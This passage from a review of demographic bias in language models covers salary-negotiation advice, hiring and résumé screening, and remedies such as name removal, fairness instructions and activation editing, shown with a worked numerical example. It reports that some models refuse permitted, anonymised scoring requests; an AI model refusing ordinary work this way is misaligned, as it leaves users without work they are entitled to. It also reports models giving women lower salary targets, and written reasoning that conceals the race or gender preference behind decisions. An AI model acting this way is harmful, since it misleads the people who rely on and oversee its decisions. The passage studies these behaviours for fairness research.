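| Llama 3.2 Vision | 21.9% | 20.3% | 25.6% |

Four models (Ovis2.5, InternVL3 and the two Qwen models) account for nearly nine-tenths of the age gap. GPT-5.2 had almost none.

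### What a model acting as judge can tell

Khazaie and colleagues checked these answers for bias with DeepEval, a software package that uses another language model as the judge instead of human readers. The judge first lists the opinions in an answer, then classifies each one as biased or unbiased. This makes it practical to check more than 46,000 written answers per model, but the bias rates depend on what the judge classifies as biased, and the paper does not identify the judge model.

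An answer can be flagged even if it is favorable to the person in the photograph. Praising an older man for looking authoritative relies on his appearance just as much as calling him out of touch does. The higher rate of flagged answers for men therefore does not mean that the models treated men worse.

Some questions also invite answers that the judge penalises. One asks what concerns a recruiter might have about the candidate. If a model replies that a recruiter might wrongly assume an older applicant is bad with computers, it is warning against a prejudice, but the judge may score the answer as prejudiced. Age is a more obvious thing to mention about a 63-year-old than about a 28-year-old, which could produce part of the gap even if the models don't favour younger people.

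The oldest group had only 110 photographs, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. But the age gap appeared in most of the models and in all three fields, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. To find out what the gap consists of, people would have to read a sample of the flagged answers and record whether each one helped or harmed the candidate.

### What to ask for in a salary negotiation

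In all these tests, the model assesses someone for a third party. A user who asks a chatbot for advice makes the final decision, but may base it on worse information than other users get.

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked models 86,000 times for advice on negotiating a job offer. In the first 6,000 requests, the user stated their gender and was a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant, aged 35 or 45. On average, the models recommended a salary $2,408 higher for men than for women in otherwise identical situations.

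The researchers preregistered their predictions for the other 80,000 requests, which conveyed gender only through first names and pronouns. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each received 20,000 of them. All four recommended higher targets for men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude, and averaged $5,820 across the four models. The other two gaps must therefore have averaged about $2,900, so Claude accounts for more than two-thirds of the sum of the four gaps.

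If an employer paid what each candidate asked for and then gave annual raises of 3%, the gap in Llama's salary advice would cost a woman about $18,000 over ten years, and the gap in Claude's would cost her about $182,000. Employers rarely accept a salary request outright, and Born and colleagues did not test whether people follow the advice.

The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. An odds ratio above 1 means a model tended to rank the item higher for women.

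| Item | Odds ratio, women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options | 0.61 |

The requests contained no mention of children or of a wish to work from home. Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate how strongly each item suggests a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more strongly an item was linked with caregiving, the lower the priority the models tended to give it for men (a correlation of −0.71).

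An earlier test of five models had results in the same direction. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) quotes advice to ask for $280,000 as a woman and $400,000 as a man, but a single pair of answers is weak evidence of how large the gap usually is.

These results seem at odds with the hiring experiments by Rozado and Chupilkin, in which models generally favoured women. A model can apparently favour a woman as a candidate and still advise her to ask for less. The disparity in advice is also harder to discover, because an employer can compare the scores of men and women, but a woman who asks for advice never sees what a man would have been told.

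### What earlier messages change

Users often reveal something about themselves without giving a name. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose gender, ethnicity and age were recorded. They followed each conversation with a new question, worded the same for everyone, and compared the answers that Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave to different users. In some fields, the answers to more than half of the questions varied significantly with the user's gender or ethnicity.

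| Questions | Main differences |
|---|---|
| Salary | Lower figures for non-white and older users; higher ones for women from Llama 3 |
| Whether to see a doctor | "Yes" less often for older users, and from Qwen3 for non-binary users; more often for most non-white groups |
| Legal rights | More favourable answers for women and non-binary users from Llama 3, and for Black users from Qwen3 |
| Government benefits | Women and non-binary users less often told they were eligible |

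The differences were small, with the largest salary gap just over $400. In the published charts, gender and ethnicity shifted yes-or-no answers by roughly 0.1 in log-odds or less, which would move a 50% chance by about 2.5 points at most. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so other questions would probably show less variation.

Writing style may not be the cause, despite the paper's title, because the conversations also differed in subject. Many were about values or controversial topics, and some users may have stated who they were. Tonneau and colleagues found that models hardly ever inferred that a user was Black from earlier conversations, which makes it more likely that the models here reacted to content or tone than to a guess about race. Most of the Black users were from Africa, so the results are not evidence about Black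 Americans.

Llama 3 suggested higher salaries for women, which contradicts the advice Llama 3.3 gave in the negotiation study. Kearney and colleagues asked for a starting salary after an unrelated conversation, whereas Born and colleagues included a name in the prompt and asked for a negotiating target. Either difference could have contributed to the conflicting results, as could the newer version of the model.

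### Equal access, different tone

Even when two users get the same recommendations, one may get a more confident-sounding answer. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) put 30 career questions to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, both since superseded. Each question came from eight kinds of user, covering every combination of younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. Neither model refused to answer any of these users.

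The researchers then counted hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps". GPT-4 scored 0.73 for younger American-born men and 0.40 for older American-born women. Llama's answers were less positive in tone for older immigrant women than for younger immigrant men.

The paper defines the hedging score as a rate per 100 words, but every published average is a multiple of 1/30, as it would be if the score were a simple count of hedging words averaged over 30 answers. If the scores are counts, GPT-4 used 22 hedging words in total with the younger men and 12 with the older women. That difference is one extra hedging word, such as "might", in every three answers, which few users would notice.

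Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared 28 pairs of users on four measures for each of two models. They did not correct for making 224 comparisons, about 11 of which would look significant by chance. They describe the findings as exploratory, and the study is best treated as a reason to measure tone in a larger test. Its more secure result is that refusal rates can be identical across users, so they cannot be used to compare the quality of the answers.

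### When tailoring is a service

Much of a chatbot's value comes from fitting its answers to the person, so it should not give everyone the same answer. But it is hard to decide which facts about the person it may use and how sure of them it must be.

A salary target should depend on the job, the location, the employer and the candidate's experience. These were the same for the men and women in the negotiation study, so the dollar gap is a disparity with no obvious justification. One possible defence is that employers react badly to women who ask for more. A model that accounts for this risk should explain it and let the user decide, instead of lowering the figure without explanation.

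The ranking of parental leave and stock options is easier to defend. Women may on average care more about flexibility, in which case the models are predicting what users want. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has revealed no preference is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They also cite research showing that the difference between men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms shrank once people saw the long-term cost in pay. Their argument is strong because the model can easily ask users what they prefer. Putting remote work first is good advice for a woman who writes that she has a baby and wants to work from home, and a man who writes the same should get the same list.

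Medical advice is different because age and sex can change the right answer. Taking ibuprofen every day is riskier at 75 than at 25, so giving both users the same advice would serve one of them badly. But different advice is justified only when the attribute matters to the question. For the symptoms that Kearney and colleagues used, a doctor had checked that the advice should not depend on who was asking, so sending older users to a doctor less often could not be justified as tailoring.

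The models were more likely to recommend a doctor's visit to most non-white groups than to white users, but it is harder to say who was worse off here. White users got the worse advice if the symptom needed attention, while the other groups faced a needless trip and perhaps a bill if it did not. Kearney and colleagues measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct, so their results cannot show which group was worse off.

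Even when age matters, a model that guesses it from someone's writing will sometimes guess wrong, and the user will not know that the advice was meant for a person of another age. The model can instead ask the user's age in one line. The style of an answer can vary more freely than its content. For example, a plainer explanation may help a user who writes in short, simple sentences, as long as it still includes the warning about stomach bleeding.

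## Attempts to correct disparities

An employer that finds a disparity in a hiring model can hide information from the model or add an instruction to the prompt. If it has access to the model's internals, it can also alter the calculations that a name triggers. Retraining the whole model is usually left to the developer. Because most experiments on these remedies concern hiring, much less is known about how to correct a model that assesses loans or gives medical advice.

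### Removing names and labels

The simplest remedy is to delete the applicant's name. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tried this in Japan, where women hold only about 11% of management posts and a model that copied local practice might favour men. They converted 60 American résumés from finance and healthcare into the standard Japanese format, and put 12 women's and 12 men's first names on each. They chose names whose last sound and last written character strongly indicate gender, and gave everyone the surname Sato. Five models scored each candidate from 1 to 10 for two jobs, such as finance manager and secretary. With three versions of the prompt, that made

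5 models × 60 résumés × 2 jobs × 24 names × 3 prompts = 43,200 requests.

Candidates with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The models gave whole-number scores, so this amounts to one extra point in about one comparison in six. They also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture. The abstract reports the preference in all five models. It was clear in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but in Llama 3.3 70B it was small enough to be due to chance. The number of comparisons is uncertain, because the design should give 7,200 pairs of scores for the basic prompt but the main result uses 2,976.

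In one version of the prompt, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that detects personal details, replaced each name with a placeholder. The women's advantage fell from 0.139 points to almost nothing in the four models that could be compared. This was expected because the man's and woman's files were identical without the names. The filter caught every name, but GPT-4o refused 42% of the filtered requests, apparently because the placeholder triggered GPT-4o's own safety filter. The other models gave different scores to identical files in about 17% of pairs, even at the setting that is supposed to make answers repeatable.

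Real applications from men and women differ in more than the name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could guess an applicant's ethnicity and gender from a résumé without a name. They wrote 100 résumés for real jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. For example, a "Malay" résumé might list Malay as a language and volunteering at a mosque, and a man's might mention building computers. The table gives Gemini 3 Flash's F1 scores, which combine the share of a group's members the model identifies with the share of its guesses for that group that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

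| Details left in the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

These details also changed the results. Across 18 models, the most and least successful groups differed by an average of 6 to 7 percentage points, whether a model chose between two résumés or scored them separately. Résumés suggesting Chinese or white men generally did best, and those suggesting Malay or Indian applicants did worst.

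Some of the details could be relevant to a job, since an employer hiring an engineer might reasonably value a robotics club. But the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested when the only difference was the stated language, which none of the jobs required. Tan and colleagues deliberately used recognisable stereotypes, so an ordinary résumé would probably reveal less.

An employer could also delete languages and volunteering, but a clinic with Malay patients would then not know which applicants speak Malay.

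### Telling the model to be fair

Instructions are attractive because they work with any chatbot and don't require deleting any information. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested a Japanese instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The women's lead fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that chance could easily explain, and Llama's preference for women became statistically significant. They tested only one wording, so another might have worked better.

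*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested two prompt instructions for correcting disparities in hiring judgments. The models read 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns and answered whether to hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what to pay. One instruction asked the model to give a reason for its answer, and the other told it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by judging everyone fairly. The paper appeared in April 2026 but comes from a 2024 master's thesis, and its models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, are long out of date.

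With the basic prompt, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them suggested paying her less. Adding a diversity statement to the prompt and asking for reasons were meant to correct such disparities, but neither worked consistently. The diversity statement sometimes increased the disparity. When pronouns indicated gender, GPT-3.5's hiring rates did not differ detectably between genders under the basic prompt (p = 0.26), but they differed significantly once the statement was added (p < 10⁻⁸⁰). Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

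The study's overall measure of bias is less useful than these individual results. It equals 1 minus the p-value, so a gap with a p-value of 0.01 scores 0.99 and one with a p-value of 10⁻⁸⁰ scores barely more. P-values also depend on the number of answers collected and do not measure the size of a gap.

Describing the model as fair is no more dependable. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, the models played two recruiters, one with formal fairness training who used standardised methods and one without it who relied on intuition. The gap between men and women was larger with the trained recruiter in some models and smaller in others. The two recruiters also differed in years of experience, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fairness training.

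Earlier tests had been more encouraging. Anthropic's instructions, for instance, removed most of the measured discrimination from Claude 2.0's decisions about one-paragraph cases.

### When the prompt looks like a real job

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt resembles one an employer would write. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers, gave each one names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman, and asked the model whether to interview the candidate.

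Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another, from Anthropic's study, forbade discrimination both for and against historically disadvantaged groups. A third was a request to check for hidden assumptions, and the longest was an argument, several paragraphs long, that favouring any race undermines fairness. The results below are averages over the four instructions unless stated otherwise.

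In the simple version, which had no information about the employer, the racial gap was at most 2 percentage points in each of four open-weight models. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The gap rose to 12 points in Mistral Small 24B, 10 in Gemma 3 12B, 4 in Gemma 3 27B and 2 in Gemma 2 27B, always in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps of about 7 to 9 points. The models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin.

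Some of this increase occurs because the decisions became harder. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test, which left little room for a preference to show, but only 40% with the Meta text. This cannot explain the whole increase, because Mistral's racial gap still grew from about 0.2 to 0.5 on the log-odds scale, which largely adjusts for the difference in acceptance rates.

The gaps in the commercial models shrank when the prompt included a request for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. They returned when the prompt also included a statement that the company had over 200 applicants and should accept only those in roughly the top 10%. Under this rule, the average racial gaps were 5 to 8 percentage points. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4, which had rejected nearly everyone.) With one of the four instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black candidates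 and 6.3% of white ones, a gap of only about 6 points that still made white candidates half as likely to get an interview.

Meta's page included passages about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages, but the preference remained about as large. The preference also appeared when the added text described Palantir and a job in Texas. They did not find out what in the added text triggered the bias.

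Naming an applicant's college was enough to cause a gap, even without the applicant's name. The researchers removed the names and added a line saying the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. In the four open models, applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, had an advantage of 2 to 8 points over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may differ in prestige as well as racial makeup, though the researchers chose ones of broadly similar standing.

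### Reasons that hide the preference

Reading a model's explanations may not show an employer that race or gender affected its hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks searched models' written reasoning for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review it. Neither search found a case where race or gender was given as a reason. They then examined Claude Sonnet 4's longer reasoning on 63 résumés where changing the candidate's race or gender had reversed the decision, and again found no such case.

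In one pair, Tamika Williams and Todd Baker had the same 20 years of mostly military experience and the same unpolished résumé. In its reasoning about Williams, the model treated the format as a minor issue and the technical skills as transferable, and answered yes. For Baker, it treated the format and the lack of private-sector work as grounds for rejection. Each explanation would look reasonable to someone who had not seen the other.

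*Biases in the Blind Spot* found preferences for women and minorities that were hidden in the same way. On the same set of résumés, these preferences were about 3 to 5 points, and the models' reasoning rarely cited them. In many other cases, a model's reasoning mentioned the attribute too often for the researchers to count the bias as hidden. Reading the explanations can therefore reveal some biases, but an explanation that doesn't mention an attribute is not evidence that the decision was fair.

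This is also a problem for employers that rely on a person to check the model's recommendations. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of simulated models that had racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### Editing the model's internal representations

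Karvonen and Marks's remedy edits the model's activations, the numbers that represent a piece of text at each layer, as the model processes text. Researchers have often found that a concept such as gender corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Moving a representation along this direction makes it more "female" or more "male". The edit moves every representation to the same neutral point along the direction.

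For race, the procedure at each layer is as follows:

1. Run the model on texts about Black people and texts about white people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages **r₁** and **r₂**.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each entry by its usual spread, so that a few numbers that vary widely do not dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction **u**.
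3. Find each group's position along the direction by multiplying its average by **u** entry by entry and adding up. The midpoint is *b* = ½(**r₁** · **u** + **r₂** · **u**).
4. When the model reads a new résumé, replace each activation **v** with **v′** = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**.

The same steps give a direction for gender, and the edit applies both corrections to every word or part of a word.

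Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what happens. Suppose the averages are (4, 6) for texts about Black people and (1, 2) for texts about white people, and that both entries have a spread of 1. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so

**u** = (3, 4) ÷ 5 = (0.6, 0.8).

The Black average lies at 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2 along this direction and the white average at 2.2, so *b* = 4.7. Now the model reads one résumé under two names:

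| | Black name | White name |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before the edit | (5, 5) | (2, 1) |
| Position along **u** | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Distance to the midpoint | −2.3 | +2.7 |
| Activation after the edit | (3.62, 3.16) | (3.62, 3.16) |

The later layers now receive the same numbers under either name. The edit preserves differences at right angles to **u**. For example, if better experience had put the first candidate at (5.8, 4.4), the edit would give (4.42, 2.56), and that candidate would keep the whole advantage. But if useful information lies partly along the racial direction, the edit removes that part too, which is one way it can reduce a model's ability. The edit also leaves in place any difference that a name causes in another direction.

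Karvonen and Marks took the directions from Anthropic's invented cases and applied them to the real résumés. This was a demanding test because an earlier edit by Nguyen and Tan, which they cite, had about halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly with new prompts. The new edit reduced the average gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. It also removed most of the advantage of listing the Black colleges, which suggests that the models had reacted to the race those colleges implied.

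The table shows interview rates with the Meta text before and after the edit, calculated from the paper's detailed results. The last column shows the loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | Loss on MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | 3.7 |
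| Gemma 3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% | 0.1 |

The gaps closed in very different ways. In Mistral, Black candidates lost their advantage and white candidates' chances hardly changed. In Gemma 3 12B, both groups did much better than either had before, so the edit also made the model more lenient. An employer that adopts the edited model would have to check whether it still selects qualified people, because equal rates alone do not show that.

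Gaps under individual instructions can also be larger than the 2.5-point figure. After the edit, Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another, and these partly cancel in an average of 0.7. Because an employer uses one prompt, it needs to test that prompt rather than rely on an average of four.

The main practical obstacle is that an employer can edit an open model on its own computers, but only the developer can edit a rented model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. The edited models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Gao and colleagues found no significant gap by race or gender in a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, but their prompt had no company description or top-10% rule, so it resembled the simple test that the older models had passed.

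### Switching off parts of the model

In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) tried to find the individual units responsible for bias and switch them off permanently. They gave small models pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "old" or "young", and scored each unit by how much its activation changed between the two. Llama 3.2 1B kept 99.49% of its performance on reasoning and knowledge tests after they switched off at most 40 units, less than 0.031% of those in the relevant layers.

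However, the bias rose or fell depending on how many units Martra and colleagues switched off. The score measures the size of a unit's reaction but not its direction. Suppose one unit pushes an answer 3 points towards a stereotype and another pushes it 2 points away, for a net bias of 1. Both react strongly, so both are candidates for removal. Removing only the second raises the bias to 3. Martra and colleagues conclude that a better method would have to account for which way each unit pushes.

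*DSO* (2025) reports that existing steering methods, which adjust a model's activations to encourage or discourage some behaviour, have difficulty producing equal results across groups, perhaps because it is easier to push a model in one direction than to stop at the right point. The paper instead uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to find adjustments that reduce bias in models that handle images and text. The user can then choose how much of the model's ability to give up for less bias.

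### Correcting by retraining

Post-training is the most far-reaching correction because it changes parameters throughout the model, and developers already use it to discourage prejudice. Its results in hiring are mixed. Wang, Shen and Thaler compared 20 post-trained models with experiments on human employers, who gave equally qualified Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than white ones and disabled applicants 41% fewer than others. The models favoured Black applicants by 9% and penalised disabled applicants by only 6%. But they favoured women by 13%, compared with 4% for human employers.

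Compared with human employers, this is much closer to equal treatment for disabled applicants but further from it for women. The comparison does not show how much of this result comes from post-training. A developer that wanted neutrality would have to reward the model for giving matched candidates the same answer, and test for bias in both directions, instead of only discouraging answers that disadvantage minorities.

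### Can a blind model recognise relevant differences?

One objection to removing group information is that a model sometimes needs it. Wang, Phan and colleagues found in their difference-awareness tests that telling models to avoid bias can make them miss differences that matter. Editing the model's internals might do more damage, because the information would no longer be available. For example, a screening model that cannot connect maternity leave with having a child might treat an applicant's two-year leave as an unexplained gap and mark the applicant down.

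Karvonen and Marks reply that they want to stop race and gender from affecting particular decisions, not to erase everything the model has learned about either. The edit operates only while the model is running, so an employer can use it for screening and switch it off when the same model answers questions about parental leave. This is a good answer when the tasks are separate, but it does not help when a single task needs the information for one purpose and must ignore it for another. The small losses on MMLU do not show whether the edited model can still use this information where it is needed, since few MMLU questions depend on differences between groups. Running the difference-awareness questions with the edit on would be a better check.

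The problem is clearest with disability. Wang, Shen and Thaler note that American disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation as well as identical treatment. An employer cannot provide a screen reader for an online test if its software has hidden the fact that an applicant is blind. The usual solution outside AI is for one person to arrange the accommodation and another to mark the test. An employer can do the same with models. It can also keep applicants' race and gender for audits in a separate file that the screening model never sees.

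### Equal outputs from unequal inputs

Equalized odds is criticized for leaving earlier inequality in place, and the same objection applies to a neutral model. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women have managed a team, because earlier employers promoted men more readily. A model that ignores gender and accepts everyone with management experience has a selection ratio of 0.70. Editing the model's representation of gender will not change this ratio, because it results from a real difference in the résumés.

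When women score lower because fewer of them have management experience, the remedy lies mostly outside the model. If the job does not require that experience, the employer should drop the requirement, and if it does, the employer can train people who lack it. Raising women's scores to make up the difference would be hard to defend in the United States, where Congress banned employers in 1991 from altering employment test results on the basis of race or sex. An employer can still remove the model's reaction to names while it reviews its criteria, because that reaction can also lower the scores of women who have managed a team.

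Gao and colleagues argue that a screener that favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. They therefore reject the view, which some people may hold, that the models' present preference for women and Black applicants usefully compensates for discrimination elsewhere. The preference also seems a poor form of compensation because it goes to anyone with a name that suggests a favoured group, whether or not that person has ever lost a job to prejudice, and its size is unrelated to the disadvantage. In Mistral, it rose from 2 points to 12 after Karvonen and Marks added a page about Meta.
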